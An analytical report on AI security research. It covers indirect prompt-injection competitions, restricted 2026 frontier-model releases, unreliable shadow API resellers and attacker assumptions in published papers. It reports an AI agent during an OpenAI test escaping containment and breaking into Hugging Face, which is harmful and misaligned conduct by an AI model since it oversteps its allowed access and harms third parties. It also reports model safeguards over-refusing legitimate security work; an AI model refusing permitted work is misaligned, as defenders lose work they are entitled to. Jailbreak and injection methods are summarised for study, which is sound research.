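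### Commercial models and deployed products

Public competitions have tested commercial models on a much larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from spring 2025 in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents that used 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which suggests that researchers were right to pay attention to the new, indirect attacker.

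Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a later competition only for indirect attacks, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It covered 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

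The models were real, but the emails, shops and code repositories were simulated. Participants could also read the conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would rarely know this much, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single injection, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But the rates average the failures of beginners with the work of a few skilled participants, so a skilled attacker might do considerably better than 0.5% against the most resistant model.

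A simulation also guarantees that the agent receives the attacker's text. On the real web, the agent first has to find the page, and its software may then convert the page to simplified text or a screenshot. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) notes that this conversion can remove or alter an injection. To make tests more realistic, it includes 32,187 cases based on injections observed on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. The injected text is unchanged, but the researchers rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy.

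Tests of finished products are usually smaller. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites a study of coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These results show that deployed products are vulnerable, but a few successful attacks aren't enough to estimate how often an ordinary user would be at risk.

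### What an outsider can test on a closed product

An outsider's ability to test each line of defence depends on what the company provides:

| What the outsider has | Training the model | Restricting the system |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Can train it and compare the versions before and after | Can build a defence and compare results with and without it |
| A closed model through an API | Can measure how often injections work, but not remove the company's training | Can build a defence around the model and compare results with and without it |
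| A finished closed product | Can see only the combined effect of all defences | Can see only the combined effect of all defences |

Outsiders with API access can therefore test system-level defences properly even when the model is closed. They write the software that calls the tools, so they can add or remove permissions without the company's help. When an attack on a model-level defence fails, they may not know whether training or a filter stopped it, which was also unclear for Zou and colleagues' strings. A hosted fine-tuning service would let them add their own training, but only on top of whatever the company had already done.

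Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat seemed to filter its inputs and outputs, but they could not reproduce those filters in their mock applications because Microsoft had not disclosed them. When an injection fails on a product with undisclosed filters, the model may have ignored it, a filter may have removed it, or the software may have blocked the resulting action.

Newer tools make product tests safer but don't solve this problem. *IPI-proxy* (2026) intercepts pages from approved live websites and adds an injection before the agent receives them, so nobody else sees the altered page. However, it lists better visibility into the agent's intermediate tool calls as future work.

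Defences have had fewer realistic tests than attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services, including many that were not about prompt injection. They found that 64.3% of the attack and measurement studies included a production service among their targets, but only 30% of the studies proposing defences tested them on one. Of the 20 defences meant to keep models following their rules and their users' instructions, five had undergone a full adaptive evaluation. Part of the gap is hard to avoid, because only the company can retrain a closed model. But Zhou and colleagues found that customers could add 20 of the 50 defences in the review to an unmodified API, so researchers could test those on commercial models today.

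## Models released only to approved users

For years, researchers who wanted to test a leading commercial model usually needed only a paid account in a supported country. In 2026 that stopped being enough for some of the strongest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to certain users, and the US government helped choose some of them. The main concern was hacking, because the models had become good at finding unknown flaws in software and working out how to exploit them.

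### From Mythos Preview to Gemini 4 Argon

In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations. In early June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to expand the programme to about 200 organisations.

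Anthropic then released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Within days, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, fearing that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web (2026).

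On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that, in the company's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (MLex, *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, whom the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

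The restrictions on the two general-purpose models soon ended. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported that the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 would return the next day. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on July 9.

In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as finding flaws and analysing malware. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Defenders can use these to confirm that a flaw is exploitable or to break into systems they have permission to test.

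On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its own scale for hacking ability. It planned to release Astra to the public but limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). On September 30, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

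| Model | Who could use it at first | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing partners | Anthropic planned to expand the programme to about 200 organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The public, then nobody | Public again from July 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Vetted partners, then nobody | Approved US organisations from late June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | About 20 approved customers | General release on July 9 |
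| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | A small set of vetted US organisations | Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others, including foreign partners |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | The public, without its full hacking abilities | OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber for Daybreak users on November 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | A limited group | Google described the restriction as temporary |

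It is not always clear who made these decisions. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But OpenAI had already said that the administration was approving its customers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

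### Whether university researchers qualify

None of Glasswing's 11 named launch partners was a university, though Anthropic did not name most of the others. The June terms for Mythos 5 excluded universities outside the US. They probably also excluded most AI security groups inside it, because few of those groups run or defend critical infrastructure. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again mentioned only vetted organisations. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, mentions "vetted defenders and researchers" but does not say whether the researchers include academics.

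Daybreak accepts applications, and OpenAI's description of it does not exclude universities. However, the listed uses all involve finding and fixing flaws in other software, so they do not cover a professor who wants to test whether GPT-5.6 Cyber itself resists jailbreaks. OpenAI also has an approved-access programme for life sciences research, but it is likewise for people who want to use a model rather than study its weaknesses.

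Individuals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions on security work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer says Claude found a flaw in the engineer's own product, but its safeguards stopped the work before Claude had fixed it. The engineer says applicants must provide an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several working days for a decision, and may be refused. Data retention could be a particular problem for researchers who attack AI models, because the company would have a record of their methods before they published them.

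### The UK institute's loss of early access

The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped show the limits of screening fine-tuning data, had better access to models than most outsiders. Leading companies had been letting it test models before release, though no law required them to.

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

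Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company replied to ITPro before it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had said earlier, when it announced Mythos 5.1, that it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute could still test the public versions, as any customer could. But it would have lost the chance to report a flaw before release, and Mythos 5.1 had no public version with the same safeguards.

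The restriction may have been brief. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped its request, so the companies could again share models with the institute before release. The reversal does not require them to do so. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### Testing the public version

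Researchers without approval can study the public version of a restricted model, but it may behave very differently. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one. Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking or the life sciences, or passes them to a Claude Opus model. A researcher who sends Fable such a request may therefore be testing a filter and a different model, and can learn little from a safe answer about what Mythos would do.

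Restricting access also changes which attackers are realistic. An ordinary criminal cannot open an account for Mythos, so a paper that assumes anyone can use it does not match what Anthropic offers. But an approved user could misuse it, a thief could steal an approved user's password, and anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards might get much of what Mythos can do. This last possibility makes outside tests of Fable especially valuable.

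Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. Anthropic said its updated filter blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but would raise more false alarms during ordinary programming (SecurityBrief US). That figure is for one known technique and does not cover adaptive attacks.

OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards could flag legitimate activity as misuse, and that a flagged task sent through the API would stop. A researcher testing prompt injection could mistake a stopped task for evidence that the model resisted the attack.

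### Relying on companies' reports

When a company fully restricts a model, outsiders often have only the company's account of it. Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). The description may contain useful evidence, but researchers without access to the model can't repeat the tests or try attacks that Anthropic did not think of.

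The need for independent checks became clearer in July, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. It said later tests suggested those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the same model and safeguards.

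Government testers can provide some independent evidence, but the public may hear about it second-hand. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new protections on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

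Some of what companies report will become easier to check. OpenAI said that Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws and combined them in one attack, and that the company was informing the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and published details, other experts can judge how serious the flaws were, but they cannot judge Astra's overall hacking ability from two examples that OpenAI chose.

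### Moving to open-weight models

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the break-in with leading US models, but they declined to analyse the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (*Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns*, 2026). Hugging Face complained that the attacker had been "bound by no usage policy" (quoted by simonw in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

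Switching did not necessarily mean using a much weaker model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at multi-step tasks involving tools and cost roughly half as much to run.

On July 25 the French technology site Begeek reported that security researchers were leaving restricted US models for open-weight ones, some of them Chinese. The claim comes mainly from Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat. He described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even within programmes for approved users. The article, *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), does not say whether Begeek interviewed him or took his remarks from another publication, or how many researchers had switched.

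Paolo Stagno of the security firm CrowdFense called the approval programmes patronising, but he preferred local models for finding flaws anyway, because a cloud service might leak a discovery or use it for training. Another researcher in the article, Giuseppe Cali, did not use AI to find flaws at all. The article is good evidence that restrictions frustrated some experts, but weak evidence of a general departure.

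Later reports suggest that the problem affected more than a few individuals. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) found in September that refusals were pushing security companies towards running open-weight models on their own hardware. Cisco Talos, a security research group, called the burden of such refusals a "safety penalty" and advised organisations to track how often their models refuse.

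Approved users mostly use AI to examine other software. Academics who attack AI models have relied heavily on open weights since 2023, and the new restrictions give them another reason to continue. But tests of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 cannot show how well the safeguards around Mythos or Astra work.

### Unofficial resellers of leading models

Long before 2026, researchers in some countries could not buy access to leading US models directly. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. Resellers responded by offering what Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call shadow APIs. These resellers claim to pass requests on to the official models but do not document how. Criminals also buy resold access.

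In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined how far research depended on shadow APIs. They started with published code from papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language-model API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

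Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where companies restrict access, so regional restrictions probably created much of the demand. Price and convenience mattered too. The services the researchers tested also sold access to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose official API was not subject to the US restrictions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on three popular services between September and December 2025. To identify each model, they sent it a set of prompts and found which known model gave the most similar answers. When they tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it was right 96% of the time. On the shadow APIs, 11 of 24 combinations matched a different model from the one advertised:

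| Advertised model | Closest match on service A | Closest match on service E | Closest match on service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As advertised |
| GPT-5 mini | As advertised | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
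| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A different DeepSeek-V3 version | As advertised | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these mismatches look like a cheap model sold under an expensive name, but four point to a newer or larger model from the same company, which would not obviously save money. The two GPT-5 results are also puzzling, because the services scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, far closer than expected from a model as small as GLM-4-9B. The services may have switched between models, or the test may have detected a substitute but misidentified it.

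A second test checked whether a service's answers followed the same statistical pattern as the official API's. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, from 7 of 22 for service E to 19 of 22 for service A. This test missed nearly a fifth of the substitutions in the controlled trial, so passing it does not prove that a service is genuine.

Even the right model could give the wrong results. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but they performed much worse than the official one. The table also shows how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers used an existing jailbreak called FlipAttack on two sets of harmful requests:

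| Test of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Official API | Shadow APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 83.8% | About 37% |
| Harmfulness of answers, JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Harmfulness of answers, AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have reduced or disabled the model's reasoning to save money. Whatever the cause, a security researcher who used one of them would have underestimated the harm this jailbreak could do on Google's own service. With a different jailbreak, one service's GPT-5 mini instead scored higher than the official model (0.04 versus 0.02), but both scores are so low that the difference matters little.

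Zhang and colleagues did not repeat experiments from the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many reported false results. They also tested only three of the 17 services. But researchers who used an unverified reseller cannot reliably identify the model they attacked. Repeating their experiments may also be impossible, since four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

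### A head start for defenders

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by arguing that the organisations responsible for critical software need time to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable models. It also promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin made a similar argument about Astra, saying its abilities could help defenders find serious weaknesses but, without safeguards, could also make attackers more effective.

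Even a few months' lead over open-weight models could let defenders repair software that millions of people use. The benefit depends on how many important flaws the partners fix during that time and how soon attackers find another capable model.

Restrictions also slow some of the people they are meant to help. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate security work. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group, quoted by Begeek, said that defenders often need to exploit a bug to confirm that it is real and worth fixing. A rule that lets a model find flaws but not exploit them would therefore leave many defenders with a list of unconfirmed flaws.

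The June export controls showed that defenders could lose access to a hosted model overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios that the controls had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). That was too strong as a prediction, since Fable 5 returned within weeks and OpenAI later expanded Daybreak.

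The case for independent study is that it can find flaws in the models themselves. Outsiders with ordinary API accounts found the logprob and hidden-reasoning leaks and reported them to the companies. If only Glasswing partners can use a model, finding such flaws depends mostly on Anthropic, government testers and organisations that joined to secure their own software.

The head-start argument is a stronger reason to keep a model like Mythos from the general public than to exclude independent researchers. Adding a few vetted university groups to a programme of about 200 organisations would increase the risk of a leak only slightly, and some of those groups would look for weaknesses that the partners have little reason to seek. The groups would also need permission to attack the model itself and to publish their findings, since approval for using the model to scan other software would not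 cover either activity.

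## How research assumptions compare with practitioners and real attackers

A university group that gained access to a model like Mythos would still have to choose which attacker to imitate. Release terms limit what an attacker can see and change, but they don't determine what attackers do. Reviews of published papers, a survey of people who build AI systems and a few studies of real attacks allow a rough comparison.

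### What 88 security papers tested

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that were published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used image data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, where attackers have an obvious reason to fool a detector. Nearly 80% attacked a model in isolation from the system that would normally surround it.

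Only 20% of the 88 papers tested real systems, even though the reviewers counted popular models that anyone could download, such as GPT-2 in the study that extracted its training text. None tested what Apruzzese and colleagues call an invisible system, which makes decisions about people who may not know that it exists or when it has acted. One example is a monitor that reports suspicious computers to a company's security staff. Companies rarely let outsiders experiment on such systems, so their absence is consistent with the idea that researchers study what they can access.

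For each paper in their review, Apruzzese and colleagues recorded whether the attacker knew the model's parameters, knew what kind of data it processed, could see its outputs, and could see or change its training data. They chose not to add up the answers because every paper described a different scenario. Counting the entries in their table would not show how many papers assumed white-box or black-box attackers, because the table lists only the weakest attacker in each paper. A paper that tested both appears only as black-box. They did observe that most defence papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge.

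Authors also used the labels inconsistently. They disagreed about whether an attacker who lacks only the training data is white-box or gray-box, a point on which NIST also differs from most researchers. In one paper, a black-box attacker had no data resembling the target's, while in another the attacker started with ready-made models for the same task. A count of papers labelled "black-box" would therefore combine attackers with very different chances of success.

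### How spammers and phishers evade detection

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam. If a spammer tries to post a pornographic image with a link, Facebook first checks whether a script is doing the posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether the account is behaving unusually, for example by posting too fast. A classifier examines the image and text only after these checks.

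Most papers on this kind of attack study only the final classifier, but an attacker's queries would have to pass earlier checks to reach it. The first check looks for rapid, repeated requests, so the thousands of queries per image that Ilyas and colleagues' attacks needed would be hard to send unnoticed. A spammer whose post disappears also doesn't learn which check caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. However, the description gives no figures for how much spam gets through, so the system may be complicated without being secure.

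To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector that analyses images of web pages to identify phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave inconclusive results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these, stopping once they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector.

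The attackers relied on simple tricks that don't require gradients. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers had used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody used complex ones. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell for certain whether an altered page came from guesswork or an algorithm. They also looked only at pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A more successful attack would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the sample would have missed it.

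Competitions show that experts may prefer simple methods too. In a 2021 contest, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all ten evaded seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A one-person team used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human effort. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which would make the slowest attack here the one that took the least effort.

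A public exchange in July 2022 shows why researchers and practitioners disagree about what matters. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than finding the right change to fool a model. Since other attacks already got past Sophos's detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that he and his colleagues had never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product and had wanted to show that some ways of building a detector were much less secure than others. Both points are reasonable, because Berlin was deciding what to defend against first, while Biggio was testing how secure a detector's design was.

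### An attack that needs too much inside help

Some researchers claim that their attack would work in the real world. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines one such claim from a 2023 paper about hospital records. The attacker in that paper is a doctor or nurse who wants to view a patient's records without permission. A model checks the hospital's access logs for suspicious requests, and the attacker makes extra requests to disguise the forbidden one.

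The attack assumes white-box access to the detection model. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a hospital's technical staff would normally run such a model, so a nurse who asked to use it would already look suspicious. A nurse with help from someone on the technical staff could probably bypass the model altogether.

The attacker also needs to know about other people's requests. When the attacker knew the whole log, the forbidden request escaped detection 77% of the time and the disguising requests 100% of the time. When the attacker knew 30% of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%. The average weekly log contained 82,498 requests, so 30% is about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 requests a week. This is probably too low, because one patient can generate several requests and staff can observe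 their colleagues, but even ten times as many would be far short of 24,700.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers hold defences to a much higher standard than attacks. A defence has to survive an attacker who knows everything and can query the model without limit, while a paper presenting an attack can leave out how the attacker got such access. As a result, researchers have neglected defences outside the model, such as detecting someone who sends thousands of strange queries.

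This criticism is fair when applied to papers that claim to describe a likely attack. It is a less convincing reason to relax the tests for defences, since adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. Monitoring queries also wouldn't reveal an attacker who prepares a jailbreak on a downloaded model, as Zou and colleagues did.

### What companies let outsiders reach

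*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what people outside their companies could reach. The questions covered the training data, the model's inputs and outputs, and the model itself:

| What outsiders could reach | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Could send inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
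| Could send inputs but not see outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the model's weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Skipped at least one of the questions | 25.1% |

Among the 203 people who answered every question, about 44% allowed outsiders to send inputs and see outputs, a third allowed no access, and the rest allowed a few rarer combinations. In the full sample, white-box attacks that alter a model's input were possible against only 4.1% of models, compared with 34.6% for black-box attacks. So a paper that assumes public weights describes an unusual company, at least among those surveyed.

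The survey also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the minimum that published attacks needed:

| Queries | Black-box attacks on inputs needing this many | Model-stealing attacks needing this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
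| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. The researchers conclude that companies rarely set their limits at the numbers of queries that most attacks need, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works against a company that allows a million. About 24% of practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for 10 of the 11 attacks on inputs. Research assumptions differ more from practice at the companies that allowed few queries or none.

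Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned a model they took from elsewhere. If the original was an open-weight model, an attacker could use it as a surrogate without access to the company's version, though *Snare* found that some attacks stop working after even light retraining.

The sample leaves out many of the people most relevant to attacks on language models. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, and excluded anyone who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the answers are mainly about models that companies build or adapt, not hosted ones. The survey closed just before Meta released Llama 2 and OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service, so it can't show whether either release changed what companies allowed.

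### The attackers in papers on AI agents

Papers on AI agents usually assume much weaker attackers. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers on the uses, weaknesses and defences of agents built on language models. They first published the survey in October 2025 and have since added work from 2026. Of the papers about threats, 77 stated what access the attacker had:

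| Attacker's access to the model | Share of the 77 papers |
|---|---|
| Black-box | 51.9% |
| None | 27.3% |
| White-box | 15.6% |
| Gray-box | 5.2% |

An attacker with no access to the model can still use indirect prompt injection.

Shahriar and colleagues partly attribute the preference for black-box attacks to convenience, since researchers can study them without model weights or training equipment. They give a similar reason for the popularity of attacks through the user's request or the developer's instructions, which researchers can test without setting up tools, memory or several agents. These attacks appear in 42 of the 74 papers that identify how the attack reaches the agent.

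The choice of models may also explain the preference. GPT models appear in 237 of the 274 papers. Most GPT models are closed, and outsiders cannot run white-box attacks on those. Llama appears in 137 papers, though 31 of these only discuss it. The survey does not match models with attackers, so it can't separate the effect of closed weights from that of convenience.

Attacks on the parts that distinguish agents from chatbots are much rarer. Only five papers attack the messages agents send one another, and none attacks through an agent's review of its own work, which the survey calls reflection. Of 25 papers that measure agents' weaknesses, 14 test tool responses, one tests long-term memory, and none tests reflection or messages between agents.

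The zero for reflection depends partly on how the survey classifies failures. It describes an attack that rewrites retrieved text so that an agent checks its work too much or too little, but records the failure under reasoning. Even so, few researchers have studied attacks that corrupt information an agent stores and reuses.

Shahriar and colleagues treat the many successful black-box attacks as evidence that agents are easy to compromise. That is plausible, but the share of papers assuming black-box access measures what researchers chose to try, not how often a real attack would succeed. Success rates can also mislead, because a thief needs the agent to complete the attack, not just be diverted from its task. In the WASP benchmark, injections diverted agents up to 85.7% of the time, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in only 16.7% of cases.

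Simulations can also make agents look safer than they are. In another benchmark, RAS-Eval, agents showed 32 types of failure with real tools and 16 with simulated ones. Only 14 of the 86 papers on threats reported how many tokens or how much time an attack took, so it is hard to tell which attacks would be worth a criminal's effort.

### What the standard benchmarks leave out

In May 2026 Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an audit of what benchmarks for attacks on language models cover. They sorted attacks by what the attacker wants and which protection the attack gets around. This gave a grid of 24 combinations, on which they placed HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection:

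| Attacker's aim | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or audio | Outside material | Model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | Partly tested | Tested | Tested | Partly tested | – | – |
| Misuse of tools | – | – | – | – | Tested | – |
| Stolen information | – | – | – | – | Tested | – |
| Disrupted service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The three benchmarks cover at most six combinations, and three other benchmarks that the researchers checked add no new ones. The untested attacks include one that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal.

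The one-quarter coverage figure makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the 24 combinations contain no known attack, and when Iyer and colleagues weighted the rest by the number of attack types in each, coverage rose to about 80%. The boundaries between combinations are also debatable. Iyer and colleagues list no attack type that steals information through outside material, yet they count two benchmarks as testing for it. Their finding that no benchmark tests for disrupted service is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on such details.

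Iyer and colleagues argue that attacks on availability may be among the most serious for a company, since they can run up an unlimited bill. They show that such attacks are possible but give no evidence of how often criminals use them.

### No count of attacker access spans a release

It is tempting to arrange these studies by date and conclude that researchers moved from white-box attacks on images to black-box attacks on agents as companies changed what they released. But the studies counted different things:

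| Study | Sample | Period | What it counts about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 papers on machine-learning security | 2019 to 2021 | Recorded for each paper, but not totalled |
| *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* | 271 practitioners | April to July 2023 | What their companies allow |
| Shahriar and colleagues | 274 papers on agents, 77 of which state the attacker's access | Up to 2026 | One total for all years |
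| Iyer and colleagues | 932 papers on attacking language models | 2023 to mid-2026 | None |

No published count appears to compare the access that papers assumed before and after any of these releases, though two come close. One, by Apruzzese and colleagues, covers papers from before and after June 2020, when OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API. The share of those papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021. However, that share measures the data the papers used rather than the attacker they assumed, and papers also moved to audio, graphs and games, which had nothing to do with GPT-3.

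Iyer and colleagues found that attacks aiming for forbidden output fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that misuse systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. This fits the spread of agents, but their collection has only three papers from the first half of 2023, too few for a useful baseline from before companies connected chatbots to the web. They also excluded attacks on training, so their data don't cover the effect of OpenAI opening its fine-tuning service.

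Their collection may not represent the field either. It came from one company's database, which they found contained only eight of 26 relevant papers cited in another survey. The best evidence that releases changed the assumed attacker is still the timing of individual papers and the reasons stated in them.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Criminals in 2026 used models that companies had released. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have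 prevented nearly all of them.

These attackers used AI to attack other targets. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network has not necessarily fooled, copied or altered the model. The report therefore shows which forms of access criminals found useful, but not that they use the methods in most papers on AI security.

Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI can overlap. For example, a criminal might jailbreak a hosted model to get help with hacking. Someone who runs an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because people have already published thousands of versions that no longer refuse requests. This makes retraining a more realistic concern than the gradient-guided strings that many papers study. However, the agency's findings, as CyberScoop describes them, don't establish whether the attackers used retrained models.

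Resold access also makes suspending accounts less effective, because a criminal who buys from a reseller may switch to another. The criminal also can't be sure of getting the advertised model, as the study of shadow APIs found.

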